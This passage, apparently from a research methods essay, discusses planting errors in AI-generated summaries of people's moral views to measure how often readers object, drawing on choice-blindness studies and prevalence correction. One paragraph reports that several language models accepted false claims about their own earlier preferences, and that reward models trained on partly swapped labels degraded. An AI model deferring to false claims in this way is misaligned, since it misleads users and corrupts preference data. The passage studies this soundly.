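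It also helps to ask participants to replace a statement they reject. When participants in the study by Strandberg and colleagues corrected an answer, their new mark was within 9.4 points of the original on average, on a 100-point scale, so they evidently remembered roughly what they had said. A participant who restores the missing qualification to "Lying is acceptable" gives similar evidence that she noticed the error and did not click at random.

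Researchers should decide before collecting data what counts as an objection. Clicking "change" is clear enough, but in spoken or written explanations people often only hint that the answer is wrong.

### Wu's experiment with AI annotators

Wu shows how much can depend on that decision. Annotators compare AI responses so that developers can train models on their preferences. Wu recruited 50 people for this work through Prolific, an online platform, and showed each person 20 pairs of responses. On ten of these trials, after choosing the better response, the annotator saw a page headed "You selected this response as the better one" and explained the choice in writing. On four of those ten, the page showed the rejected response instead. The page did not include a letter label or the other response, so annotators had to rely on memory to notice the switch.

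Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9% (95% confidence interval 6% to 14%), and 39 of the 50 annotators objected to none. One annotator compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained the link with Venus. After the swap, the annotator praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Wu used language models to sort the explanations by the response they described, and checked the results by hand. In 21% of cases, the explanation drew on the swapped response. In 34.5%, it drew on the response the annotator had originally chosen, even though the annotator had not objected. Another 35.5% were too general to trace to either, such as "Good response. I like it". In the remaining 9%, the annotator objected.

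Wu counted an objection only if the annotator explicitly said that they had not chosen this response. Criticism of its quality did not count. Grassi and colleagues also counted clear references to the original choice. Under that broader rule, Wu's catch rate could be as high as 43.5% instead of 9%, if all 69 explanations that drew on the original response qualified. Many might not, since an explanation can match the original response without clearly referring to it.

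The 9% catch rate is also specific to Wu's task. Wu describes no button for correcting the choice, so annotators had to object in their explanations. The text was unfamiliar and they had no personal stake in it. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices were probably close calls. The sample was small, no independent human coders sorted the explanations, and Wu does not report how often annotators objected when nothing had changed. People reading about their own moral views have more to compare the text with and more reason to care, so the catch rate in a summary study should be higher.

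Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't reliably solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, but the other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. Wu also trained reward models, which score responses, on partly swapped labels. Swapping 16% of labels for one model and 33% for another halved the gap in score between preferred and rejected responses, while the usual accuracy measure fell much less.

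### What raises or lowers the catch rate

The two experiments in *Depolarizing American voters* used similar questions, but participants caught altered answers at very different rates. In the first, researchers approached people at a 2016 presidential debate and in New York parks. Participants rated Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as "trustworthy" and "decisive", by marking a line between the two candidates. The experimenter discreetly copied the answers onto a duplicate slip, moved many of the marks towards the middle and pasted the slip over the original. The 69 people who received altered forms each explained about three altered ratings aloud, and they corrected 12% of them. None suspected that anyone had tampered with the form.

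In the second experiment, 405 people answered the same questions online, and the software moved five of each person's 12 marks towards the middle. Participants corrected 41% of the 2,025 alterations, with Clinton and Trump supporters correcting them about equally often. The paper's main explanation is that people trust answers they seem to have written themselves. This applies less online, where participants can blame the software for a wrong answer.

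The researchers offer three other explanations. The online participants did not have to defend each altered rating aloud, and doing so may commit people to the rating. They took part only days before the election, when more of them may have made up their minds. And the researchers had told them to take a second look at their answers, because the order of questions sometimes influences people. The results can't distinguish between these explanations, but the study by Strandberg and colleagues makes the one about speaking aloud less convincing.

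In that study, 118 people, most of them students, used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that Sweden should abolish the monarchy. They then explained six of their answers aloud. The software had moved three of the six to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected 58.4% of 347 alterations, so corrections can be common even when people explain their answers aloud. Their reasons suggest that people can easily excuse a wrong answer when they use a computer. They blamed the equipment in about a third of corrections, said they had misread something in slightly more, and said they had changed their minds in the rest.

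Strandberg and colleagues also tried to predict who would correct the alterations. Only the extremity of the original answer was clearly a predictor. Participants' ratings of how important an issue was to them and how confident they were in their view of it added little, as did their enjoyment of demanding thought, their wish to be consistent and their interest in politics. The sample was too small to rule out moderate effects of some of these. Grassi and colleagues, however, found that people objected more often when they had been more confident in the particular choice. A summary study would therefore do better to ask how sure participants are of each verdict than how strong their moral convictions are in general.

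Strandberg and colleagues tried to separate the size of the alteration from the extremity of the answer. They measured how far the altered mark went past the midpoint and found only a small and uncertain effect on detection. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people detected 42% of the alterations that crossed the midpoint of a rating scale and 37% of those that did not, though there were only 43 of these. Even very large changes can escape notice. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, the researchers moved marks by an average of 56 mm on a 96 mm scale, and participants still left 39% of them uncorrected.

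People's trust in the researchers also affects whether they object. In the first of three experiments by Marchant and colleagues, 77 students chose between pairs of faces on a computer. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the task partway through. An actor posing as a researcher then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. Before that point, the three groups had detected 11% to 15% of swaps. The next swap was detected by 44% of the students who had heard the researcher admit he lacked the skills, compared with 11% of those who had seen the confident researcher and 13% of those who had seen no error.

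By the last swap, the groups no longer differed significantly. Marchant and colleagues found a similar, short-lived effect when an actor in the waiting room criticized the laboratory, and a weaker one when an online welcome message made the researchers seem inexperienced. In both experiments, people who expected incompetence also objected slightly more often to unaltered trials, so part of the effect may be a greater readiness to object rather than better recognition of errors.

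Explicitly warning people about possible errors may help less than one would expect. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* tested such warnings on people making eyewitness identifications. The warnings sped up detection but didn't make it more frequent. Across all conditions, participants detected 19% of the alterations at the time, or 61% counting later reports.

In a summary study, researchers can truthfully tell participants that a language model wrote the statements and that it makes mistakes. This warning may well raise the catch rate, which is fine as long as everyone whose endorsement the researchers want to interpret gets the same introduction, buttons and time. If people review their real summaries after being told that "our system has analysed your values", a catch rate from people who were warned about mistakes would make those endorsements look better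 checked than they were.

### Planting the errors that models make

Fully reversing a statement is a convenient test, but a model that has read 20 verdicts is unlikely to state the exact opposite of what most of them imply. It is more likely to turn "usually" into "always", drop a condition, or add a reason the participant never had. These errors leave much of the statement true, so they are probably harder to notice. If so, a study that plants only reversals will overstate how many of the model's real errors people catch.

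No experiment seems to have tested this with summaries, but airports face a similar problem. Many use threat image projection, a system that inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into scans of passengers' baggage to test the security officers who inspect them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 such images from their own airport. They judged 34% unrealistic, either because the object sat at an impossible place or angle or because no attacker would hide it that way. A gun might lie on top of a small purse, for instance.

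Officers at the airport detected 88% of the test images, but Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that this probably overstates the share of real threats the officers would find. They still consider the scores useful for comparing officers, because those who do well on the test images also do well in certification tests. Reversed statements may similarly show whether one way of presenting summaries makes people more attentive than another, even if they can't show what share of the model's own errors people would catch.

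To estimate that share, researchers need to base the planted errors on real ones. They could first run a pilot in which the model writes six statements for each of 30 people, or 180 in all. Two researchers would compare every statement with the person's verdicts, including the held-out ones, and interview the person about any statements that seemed doubtful. Relying on participants to point out the errors would leave out the ones that people miss.

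Suppose the pilot turns up 30 errors. In the main study, the researchers plant 60 examples of each kind, one per participant. The results might be:

| Kind of error | Errors in the pilot | Plants in the main study | Plants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualification | 12 | 60 | 18 (30%) |
| Overstated view | 8 | 60 | 21 (35%) |
| Wrong reason | 5 | 60 | 24 (40%) |
| View with no basis in the verdicts | 3 | 60 | 36 (60%) |
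| Reversed view | 2 | 60 | 42 (70%) |

If the researchers had planted only reversals, they would have reported a catch rate of 70%. Counting all 300 plants equally gives 47%. Weighting each kind of error by how often the model makes it gives 39%, because dropped qualifications make up 12 of the 30 real errors in the pilot and reversals only 2. Planting equal numbers of each kind and weighting them afterwards is better than copying the pilot's proportions, which would leave only 20 reversals and make the estimate of their catch rate very imprecise.

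The weights are based on only 30 errors, and they apply only to the model and instructions used in the pilot. A newer model might drop fewer qualifications but invent more reasons, so researchers who change models should repeat the pilot.

### How often to plant errors

Frequent plants can change the behaviour they are meant to measure, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the classic result, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

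*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on such searches. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger drops in willingness, so publication bias may have exaggerated the average, but the direction was consistent. The drop was also larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeated confirmation that nothing was there strengthens people's expectation of finding nothing.

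If reading a summary works similarly, someone who sees three altered statements out of six will object more readily than someone reading an ordinary summary, so her catch rate will overstate how often people catch errors in ordinary reading. The analogy is loose, because people in these experiments look for a known object among many others, while someone checking a summary compares each sentence with her own views. But it gives researchers a reason to plant few errors and to avoid telling participants after each response whether they were right.

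Some researchers have instead planted targets to make people more vigilant. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people looked for a T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. Scattering 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and pointing out the T after each response, reduced misses on the ordinary displays. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other.

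Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested why. People looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently planted letter, and did not search more of the display before giving up. By analogy, a participant who keeps seeing reversed statements may learn to look for reversals but still miss that a "usually" has been dropped. This is another reason to plant errors like the ones the model really makes.

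It is less clear whether planting makes people better at spotting errors or only readier to report them. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tested seven ways to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding catch trials to simulated breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

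Even one plant can considerably increase the share of errors in a short summary. If the model gets one statement in six wrong, as in the hypothetical pilot, replacing one of a participant's six statements with an error raises the expected share from 17% to 31%. To see whether this affects how people read the rest, researchers could give plants to a random half of the participants and compare how often the two halves object to genuine statements in the same positions. If people who have already seen a plant object to 12% of the genuine statements that follow, and the others object to 8%, the plant has probably made people readier to object. This design leaves only 150 plants for estimating the catch rate, but it provides 150 endorsements that no plant has influenced.

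## Working out what a catch rate shows

Suppose participants in the hypothetical study object to 45% of the altered statements. This figure alone doesn't show how many of the statements they accepted are wrong. The answer depends on three quantities:

- *h*, the catch rate: the chance that a participant objects to a wrong statement;
- *f*, the false-alarm rate: the chance that a participant objects to a correct one;
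- *p*, the true error rate: the share of the model's own statements that are wrong.

Researchers can estimate *h* from planted discrepancies and *f* from statements they know to be correct. They can then use *h* and *f* to estimate *p* roughly.

### What an acceptance is worth

A share *p*(1 − *h*) of the model's statements are wrong and get past the participant. Another share, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*), are correct and accepted. The chance that an accepted statement is wrong is therefore:

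*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 statements are wrong, and participants object to 45% of the wrong statements (*h*) and 5% of the correct ones (*f*). They object to 45 wrong statements and 45 correct ones, and accept the other 910. Of those 910, 55 are wrong, or 6.0%. A statement's chance of being wrong therefore falls from 10% to 6.0% when participants accept it, which is a useful but modest reduction.

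If *h* were only 9%, the rate in Wu's experiment with annotators, participants would accept 946 statements, of which 91 (9.6%) would be wrong. The researchers would therefore learn almost nothing from acceptance. If *h* equaled *f*, they would learn nothing, because participants would be as likely to accept a wrong statement as a correct one.

An objection is also weaker evidence of an error than it looks. If *h* is 45%, 45 of the 90 objections are to correct statements, and if *h* is 9%, 45 of the 54 are. A model that rewrote every statement a participant rejected would spoil many correct ones.

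If a summary has six accepted statements, each with a 6.0% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 31%, compared with 47% before anyone checked them. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because people who never check are overrepresented among those who accept all six statements.

### Estimating the errors in a set of summaries

Suppose each of the 300 participants receives one altered and five unaltered statements. They object to 135 of the 300 altered statements (45%) and to 135 of the 1,500 unaltered ones (9%). How many of those 1,500 are wrong?

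The magazine article *Software Quality* describes a method for a similar problem in software testing, "error seeding", which Harlan Mills of IBM proposed in 1972. One member of a test team inserts a known number of faults into a program, and the others look for faults. If they find 45% of the inserted faults, they assume that they have also found 45% of the program's own. For the summaries, the same assumption means dividing the number of objections by *h*, which gives 135 / 0.45, or 300 wrong statements, 20% of the total.

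That would be right if every objection were to a real error. Software testers can usually confirm a fault by running the program, but no such test can show whether a participant's objection is a false alarm. Medical screening also produces false alarms, since some healthy people test positive. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), by Rogan and Gladen, shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and explains how to adjust it.

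The adjustment is short. Let *q* be the share of unaltered statements to which people object. These objections come from wrong statements that people catch and correct ones that they reject by mistake:

*q* = *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Solving for *p* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

With *q* at 9%, *f* at 5% and *h* at 45%, *p* is 0.04 / 0.40, or 10%, so the model got about 150 of the 1,500 statements wrong. Error seeding, which uses the same formula with *f* set to zero, gives twice as many.

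The correction can make a big difference even when a test is good. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate validation study, the rapid test correctly identified about 94% of infected people and 97% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily have been higher than 5.3%.

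The formula becomes unreliable when *h* is close to *f*, because it then divides by a number close to zero. If participants caught only 9% of the plants and the other figures stayed the same, the formula would give an error rate of 100%, meaning that all 1,500 statements were wrong. If they caught 8%, it would give 133%. Edwards and colleagues note that impossible results like this can arise when the error rates come from a study whose participants or conditions differ from those of the main study. Here, an impossible result would suggest that people respond to the planted statements differently than to the model's own errors, or that the estimate of *f* is wrong.

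### Measuring false alarms

Even a general statement that fits all of a participant's verdicts is an imperfect control for estimating *f*, because it may misdescribe her reasons and an objection to it might be justified. Repeating one of her own answers verbatim, such as "You said that the nurse's lie was permissible," avoids this problem because the researchers have her answer on record. They should choose a verdict she gave in both rounds of the blind repeat, so that it is unlikely to have been a slip.

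If each participant receives one verbatim repeat of their own answer alongside the six statements, and 15 of the 300 object to it, the estimated false alarm rate *f* is 5%. Participants should be able to confirm that they gave an answer but say they no longer agree with it, because otherwise a change of mind would count as a false alarm.

Verbatim repeats may make *f* look too low, because people can probably recognise their verdict on the nurse more easily than they can judge a generalisation about lying. If they really object to 7% of correct generalisations, the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 5.3%, or from 150 wrong statements to 79. Researchers can check this by also measuring how often people object to general statements that fit every relevant verdict in both rounds. Some of those objections will be justified, so this second figure is more likely to be too high, and *f* should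 lie between the two.

Taya and colleagues found no false alarms when 32 people typed explanations of their choices between faces. Error seeding would give the right answer if the same were true of summaries, but people have more room to question a summary than a face they chose a moment ago. A person may have second thoughts about "Lying is acceptable when the truth would only cause pain" even if it describes her well.

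Edwards and colleagues' formula gives the 10% estimate in this example a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the 1,500 statements could contain from about 50 to 250 errors. About two thirds of the variance comes from the estimate of *f*, which is based on only 300 verbatim repeats. Giving each participant three verbatim repeats would reduce the margin to 5 points. These margins assume that all responses are independent, and they are too narrow if some people object much more readily than others.

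### When real errors are harder to catch

The largest uncertainty is one that no margin of error covers. The calculation assumes that people catch the model's own errors as often as the planted ones. Suppose they catch 45% of the plants but a different share of the real errors. The same data, with objections to 9% of unaltered statements and a false-alarm rate of 5%, would then have very different meanings:

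| Share of real errors that people catch | Wrong statements among the 1,500 | Share of accepted statements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 92 (6%) | 2% |
| 45% | 150 (10%) | 6% |
| 30% | 240 (16%) | 12% |
| 15% | 600 (40%) | 37% |

If people catch only 15% of the real errors, then the model got 40% of its statements wrong, and more than a third of the statements people accepted are false. A researcher who relied on the planted errors would report 6%.

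Differences of this size are plausible. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (McLaughlin and Somerville, 2013), 98 people built pension portfolios of three to six funds and then explained their selections as shown on a screen. In the second of five rounds, the experimenters replaced one fund with another of similar type and risk, and 24.5% of participants noticed, which ended the experiment for them. In the fourth round, the replacement was much riskier or much safer than the original, and 33.8% of the remaining participants noticed.

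McLaughlin and Somerville reason that people who spotted the similar replacement fund would also have spotted the dissimilar one, which would raise the catch rate for dissimilar funds to 50%. The true value probably lies between 33.8% and 50%. All participants saw the similar replacement first, so practice may account for some of the difference in catch rates. But if a study planted errors as obvious as the dissimilar funds, with a catch rate of 50%, while the model's own errors were as subtle as the similar funds, the study would estimate an error rate of 9% when the true rate was about 21%.

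Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. The computer scientist Andrews compared real software faults with two kinds of artificial ones. Faults that people inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than the real faults, while faults that a program generated by applying fixed rules were similar to the real ones. A researcher who tries to write a hard-to-spot alteration may likewise make it subtler than anything the model would produce. Even when the planted errors copy errors from a pilot, researchers should report the estimate for several values of *h* rather than one.

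### One or two plants cannot classify a person

One or two plants per person are too few to separate participants who check their summaries from those who don't. If everyone had the same 45% chance of objecting to a plant, 55% would miss a single plant by chance and be wrongly labelled careless. With two plants, 30% would miss both and 20% would catch both.

People differ in how carefully they read, but one or two planted errors are a weak test of who is careful. Suppose half of the participants are careful and catch 70% of errors, and the other half are careless and catch 20%. The average is again 45%. With one planted error, 27% of the people who miss it are careful, and 22% of the people who catch it are careless. Even among people who miss two, 12% are careful.

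*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* shows how much a person's score can depend on the material. The same 60 people saw three swaps among pairs of neutral faces and three among pairs of sad faces. Including swaps they reported only later, they detected 34% of those with neutral faces and 18% of those with sad faces. With sad faces, the number of people who caught none rose from 27 to 36, and the number who caught all three fell from eight to one.

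The results with neutral faces also suggest that more than chance was involved. If everyone had the same 34% chance of catching each swap, about 17 people would have caught none and two or three would have caught all three. In fact, 27 caught none and eight caught all three. Either some people are better at detecting swaps, or catching one swap makes people look for more. Three trials per person aren't enough to tell which. Researchers should therefore treat the catch rate as describing a group reading a certain kind of summary under certain conditions.

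### Why researchers should not exclude people who miss a plant

Excluding participants who miss a planted error can distort a study's results, though some researchers will want to do so on the grounds that these participants' endorsements are worthless. If the study only describes its participants, the results will cover a smaller group, selected partly by luck. In a randomised experiment, the exclusion can create an effect where none exists.

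Suppose researchers randomly give half of the 300 participants a plain summary and half a conversational one, and then ask everyone to judge the nurse again. Neither format affects anyone's verdict. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, prove with an example of the following form that exclusion can still mislead. The participants belong in equal numbers to three types:

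| Type of participant | Verdict on the nurse | Catches the plant in a plain summary | Catches the plant in a conversational summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Permissible | No | Yes |
| B | Not permissible | Yes | No |
| C | Not permissible | Yes | Yes |

A third of each group misses the planted error, so the two formats look equally easy to check. If the researchers exclude those people, the plain group keeps types B and C, none of whom excuse the nurse, and the conversational group keeps types A and C, half of whom do. The researchers would then conclude that conversational summaries make people far more tolerant of lying, even though a third of each group excuses the nurse when everyone is included.

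Aronow and colleagues found a similar imbalance in a real experiment. They repeated a survey on whether Americans would support using nuclear weapons against a terrorist laboratory, with different groups reading different estimates of how well conventional weapons would work. In two of the groups, 6.4% and 7.5% of people failed a question about what they had read. Women made up 24.9% of those who failed in the first group and 63.7% in the second, so similar failure rates don't show that excluding people who fail is harmless.

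Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) show in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that selecting participants in this way can even reverse a result. They asked about 1,200 people whether they would vote to keep a Colorado judge in office, and told a random half that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. The information lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But among people who placed the judge close to themselves politically, it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points.

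The selection caused the reversal. People who learned of Trump's interest thought the judge was more conservative, so those who still felt close to her were more conservative themselves than the people who felt close to her in the other group. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had selected participants or adjusted results using something that the treatment might have changed.

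This problem is extreme when a study compares people who read their summary with people who don't, because only the readers can miss a planted error. Excluding readers who miss one would leave the more careful readers in one group and everyone in the other, and careful people may well give steadier verdicts whatever they have read.

The main comparison should therefore include everyone. Researchers who need a measure of attention can take it before they assign people to groups, for instance by planting an error in a short record of each participant's answers about food or music. Aronow and colleagues show that excluding people who fail a check made before assignment doesn't bias the comparison, though the result then applies only to people who pass. However, measuring people before a treatment can change how they respond to it, as Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) analyse in *Priming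 bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*.

### Noticing without objecting

The catch rate counts objections, and people can notice an error without objecting to it. Grassi and colleagues argue that this is common enough to cast doubt on choice blindness itself. Across their experiments with photographs and faces, participants later picked out 135 of the 206 swaps they had not objected to, or 65.5%.

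Guessing explains little of this. When participants tried to identify the swapped pairs, they wrongly picked about 3% of the unswapped photographs and 9% of the unswapped faces. Allowing for guesses at those rates lowers the overall figure only from 65.5% to about 63%. The memory test for faces probably missed some swaps that participants had noticed but not mentioned, because they later identified only 53% of the swaps they had reported aloud.

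A more serious objection is that once the experimenters had explained that some pictures were swapped, participants may have worked out which ones. A participant who remembered choosing the lake and later explaining why she liked the bridge could deduce that this pair had been swapped, even if she had noticed nothing at the time. Grassi and colleagues accept that such inferences may have influenced the results.

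Two other findings make this explanation less convincing for the photographs. Before the debriefing, the experimenters asked whether participants had noticed anything special about the experiment, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the changed selections. People's pupils also widened at swaps they did not report. Grassi and colleagues could use pupil size to tell swapped from unswapped pictures with 65.5% accuracy, but they could not tell reported swaps from unreported ones better than chance.

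Pupils widen with both surprise and mental effort. An earlier eye-tracking study that Grassi and colleagues discuss found the same widening at unreported swaps and attributed it to effort without awareness. The pupil results show that people respond to swaps they don't mention, but not that they could have said what was wrong.

Researchers who believe that people miss the swaps have often pointed to how participants react when they learn about the trick. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, note that detections in the first face experiment rose only from 13% to 26% after the experimenters gave participants more chances to say they had noticed. McLaughlin and Somerville ended with increasingly direct questions, the last of which asked whether participants had noticed the experimenters switching their portfolio options. These questions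 produced only six more detections.

But surprise at the debriefing is weak evidence. A person who saw the wrong picture and assumed she had pressed the wrong key would be sincerely surprised to learn of a trick. Someone who went along with an obvious mistake may also be too embarrassed to admit it. In other experiments, many people reported swaps only afterwards. In the study by Taya and colleagues, 12 of 32 people objected to a swap at the time, and another 12 mentioned the swaps when asked afterwards about problems with the task.

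A better test is to remove the reasons for keeping quiet. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, reports that people still fail to detect false feedback when researchers instruct them to look for it, which politeness can't easily explain. Some people therefore seem to miss the change while others notice it and say nothing, in proportions that probably vary with the material. Photographs of different scenes are easy to remember, so most people who said nothing may have noticed. Unfamiliar faces and the details of a pension fund are harder to remember.

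Many participants who missed a switch seem to have explained their original choice without properly looking at the screen. McLaughlin and Somerville had raters classify 115 explanations from participants who did not notice a switched fund. About 62% described the fund the participant had originally chosen, and only 20% clearly fitted the replacement. In Wu's experiment, about a third of explanations described the original choice. In a summary study, a person could similarly accept "Lying is wrong even when the truth would only cause pain" while thinking of her own, opposite view.

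The study has recorded a false endorsement, whatever the person was thinking. The chance that an accepted statement is wrong depends on how often people object, so it remains 6.0% in the earlier example even if everyone who accepted an error had silently noticed it. An AI system that relies on the summary would be equally misled.

Errors that people notice but don't report matter more for deciding what to change. The catch rate is the share of errors that people notice multiplied by the share of those that they report. A rate of 45% could mean that people notice half of the errors and report 90% of those, or that they notice 90% and report half of those. Researchers should help people compare the statements with their views in the first case, and make it easier to object in the second.

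### Lowering the threshold for an objection

People also differ in how sure they want to be before they speak up. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*. Participants briefly saw a cross and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 28.6% of participants said no. Yet 63.6% of them correctly answered whether the line had been on the left or the right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. We would expect this result if about a quarter of them had seen where the line was and the rest guessed, though many may instead have had a faint impression of it.

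In another experiment, Nartker and colleagues also questioned people who had been shown no extra object. Only 7.2% of them claimed to have noticed something, compared with 71% of those who had been shown one. People were therefore more likely to miss a real object than to report one that wasn't there. Nartker and colleagues call this a conservative threshold, which people may adopt because they doubt what they saw or don't want to seem distracted from their task.

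The same analysis, called signal detection theory, applies to objections. In this theory, each statement produces some feeling of wrongness, which varies between statements but is usually stronger for wrong ones. People object when the feeling passes their threshold. In the simplest version, the feelings about wrong statements and those about correct statements follow bell curves of equal width. A catch rate of 45% with a false-alarm rate of 5% then implies a high threshold. If participants lowered it to midway between the two curves, they would catch 78% of the wrong statements but also object to 22% of the correct ones.

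With a true error rate of 10%, this would reduce the share of accepted statements that are wrong from 6.0% to 3.1%, but it would also reduce the share of objections that are to real errors from 50% to 28%. This may be worthwhile if an objection only starts a conversation about the statement, but not if the model rewrites the statement automatically. A study that encourages people to object must measure *f* again, since a rise in the catch rate may come partly or entirely from a lower threshold for objecting.

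### Guided recall

Another approach is to help people remember their views before they see the summary. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment with three swaps per person. For two of the swaps, participants explained their choice in the usual way and detected about as few as in the original study. For the other, the experimenter first returned the picture face down and interviewed them about how they had chosen. With this help, they detected the swap in 80% of cases.

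The interviewer asked people to think back to the moment of choosing and describe what they had seen, heard and felt. When they began to justify the choice or talk about their general tastes, the interviewer led them back to that moment. This suggests that people often miss a swap because they never think back to their choice, even though they could.

In a summary study, an interviewer could ask a participant to recall how she judged the nurse, and what she was thinking about at the time, before showing her the statement about lying. The interviewer would have to avoid revealing the participant's recorded answer. The method takes skill and time, and it may work less well for a generalisation drawn from 20 cases than for one recent choice. It could also make people object to correct statements that don't match the one case they have just recalled, so researchers would need to include verbatim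 repeats and correct general statements in the guided sessions too. The resulting catch rate would apply only to endorsements given after the same kind of interview.

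## Limiting deception and testing recognition openly

A participant who accepts a planted error may come to believe it. If 300 people each read one altered statement and 45% object, the other 165 have accepted a false description of their views. One of them might accept "Lying is wrong even when the truth would only cause pain", start to think of herself as strict about lying, and condemn the nurse she excused a week earlier. The researchers would then have changed the view they were trying to measure, and an AI system fitted to her later answers would reproduce the change.

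Planting errors without telling people deceives them. Researchers can deceive fewer people, warn participants that the summary may contain errors, or ask people to pick their own summary from several instead of planting an error.

### What the ethics rules require

The ethics code of the American Psychological Association (APA), which Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reproduces, allows deception only if a study's expected scientific, educational or applied value justifies it and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends, and let participants withdraw their data.

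The code's rules on consent, which Texas State University's *Research Ethics* reprints, require researchers to tell people a study's purpose, expected length and procedures, and their right to decline or leave. Researchers who hide planted errors can't describe their procedures in full, so they need to explain to an ethics committee what they are leaving out and why. The details may change, because a task force is revising the code. Public comment on the draft ended in March 2025, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

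The hardest condition to meet is that no effective alternative to deception is feasible. To test whether people *can* spot an error, researchers could tell them that there is one. They need to hide it only to measure how often people object in ordinary reading, and even then they don't have to deceive everyone. Planting errors in 60 people's summaries instead of 300 widens the margin of error on a 45% catch rate from about 6 percentage points to about 13. That would be precise enough for many studies, and the 60 could be people whose summaries nobody intends to use.

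Letting participants withdraw their data can affect the results, because people who missed the error may be embarrassed and therefore more likely to withdraw. If 16 of the 165 who missed it withdrew and nobody else did, the catch rate would rise from 45% to 47.5%. Researchers should report how many people withdrew.

Some participants will be angry about the deception. Complaints to ethics committees are rare, but Athabasca University's *Principle E* cites a finding that the most common kind concerns "intensely negative reactions to being purposely misled". It advises researchers to be ready to justify the study's scientific merit to the people they misled.

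### When to debrief if a retest follows

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what a study was really about and correcting any false beliefs it gave them. If participants judge the cases again three weeks after reading their summaries, the APA code could allow researchers to delay debriefing until that retest, because data collection ends then. But under the code, researchers should also explain the deception as early as is feasible, and most studies have no good reason to wait. Researchers who only want to know whether people still endorse the genuine statements can reveal the planted error at the end of the first session, when they show the participant the original statement.

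Delaying the debriefing makes sense if the researchers want to know whether an accepted error lasts, but some participants will then spend three weeks with a false belief about their own morals. Athabasca University's *Principle H*, which quotes APA principles from 1982, gives researchers who delay debriefing a special responsibility to monitor the study and prevent harm. The researchers also need a way to reach participants who drop out, because they would otherwise never learn about the planted error.

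Whatever the timing, researchers should remove the altered statement before anyone uses the summary to fit an AI system.

### Whether debriefing undoes the change

Nakamura and Kawabata (2013), in *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, tested whether a preference survives when people learn that the choice behind it was random. Participants first rated 240 computer-generated faces from 1 to 8. The experimenters then said that two faces would flash on the screen for about 10 milliseconds and asked participants to pick the one they preferred by intuition. The computer actually flashed two copies of an unrelated face. After the participant pressed a key, it showed two other faces, usually ones the participant had rated equally, with a coloured frame around the supposed choice. In the first experiment, 20 people later rated the "chosen" faces higher than before, while their ratings of the others did not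 change.

In the fourth experiment, 22 people did the same, but before the final ratings the experimenter explained the trick in writing and aloud, with a diagram. Everyone then signed a form. Their ratings of the chosen faces still rose.

The evidence is weak because the difference between chosen and rejected faces was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard, and every participant in this experiment was debriefed, so there was no comparison group. Relative to the variation between participants, the increase was about a quarter smaller than in the first experiment, but groups of about 20 are too small to show whether debriefing made it smaller. At most, researchers can conclude that they shouldn't assume a clear and immediate explanation will restore people's earlier views.

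Nakamura and Kawabata also found that ratings of the chosen faces did not rise when participants had to pick the face they liked less, or the rounder one. The increase seems to have depended on people believing they had picked a face because they liked it. A statement headed "your view" encourages a similar belief, so it may influence people more than the same sentence from a stranger would.

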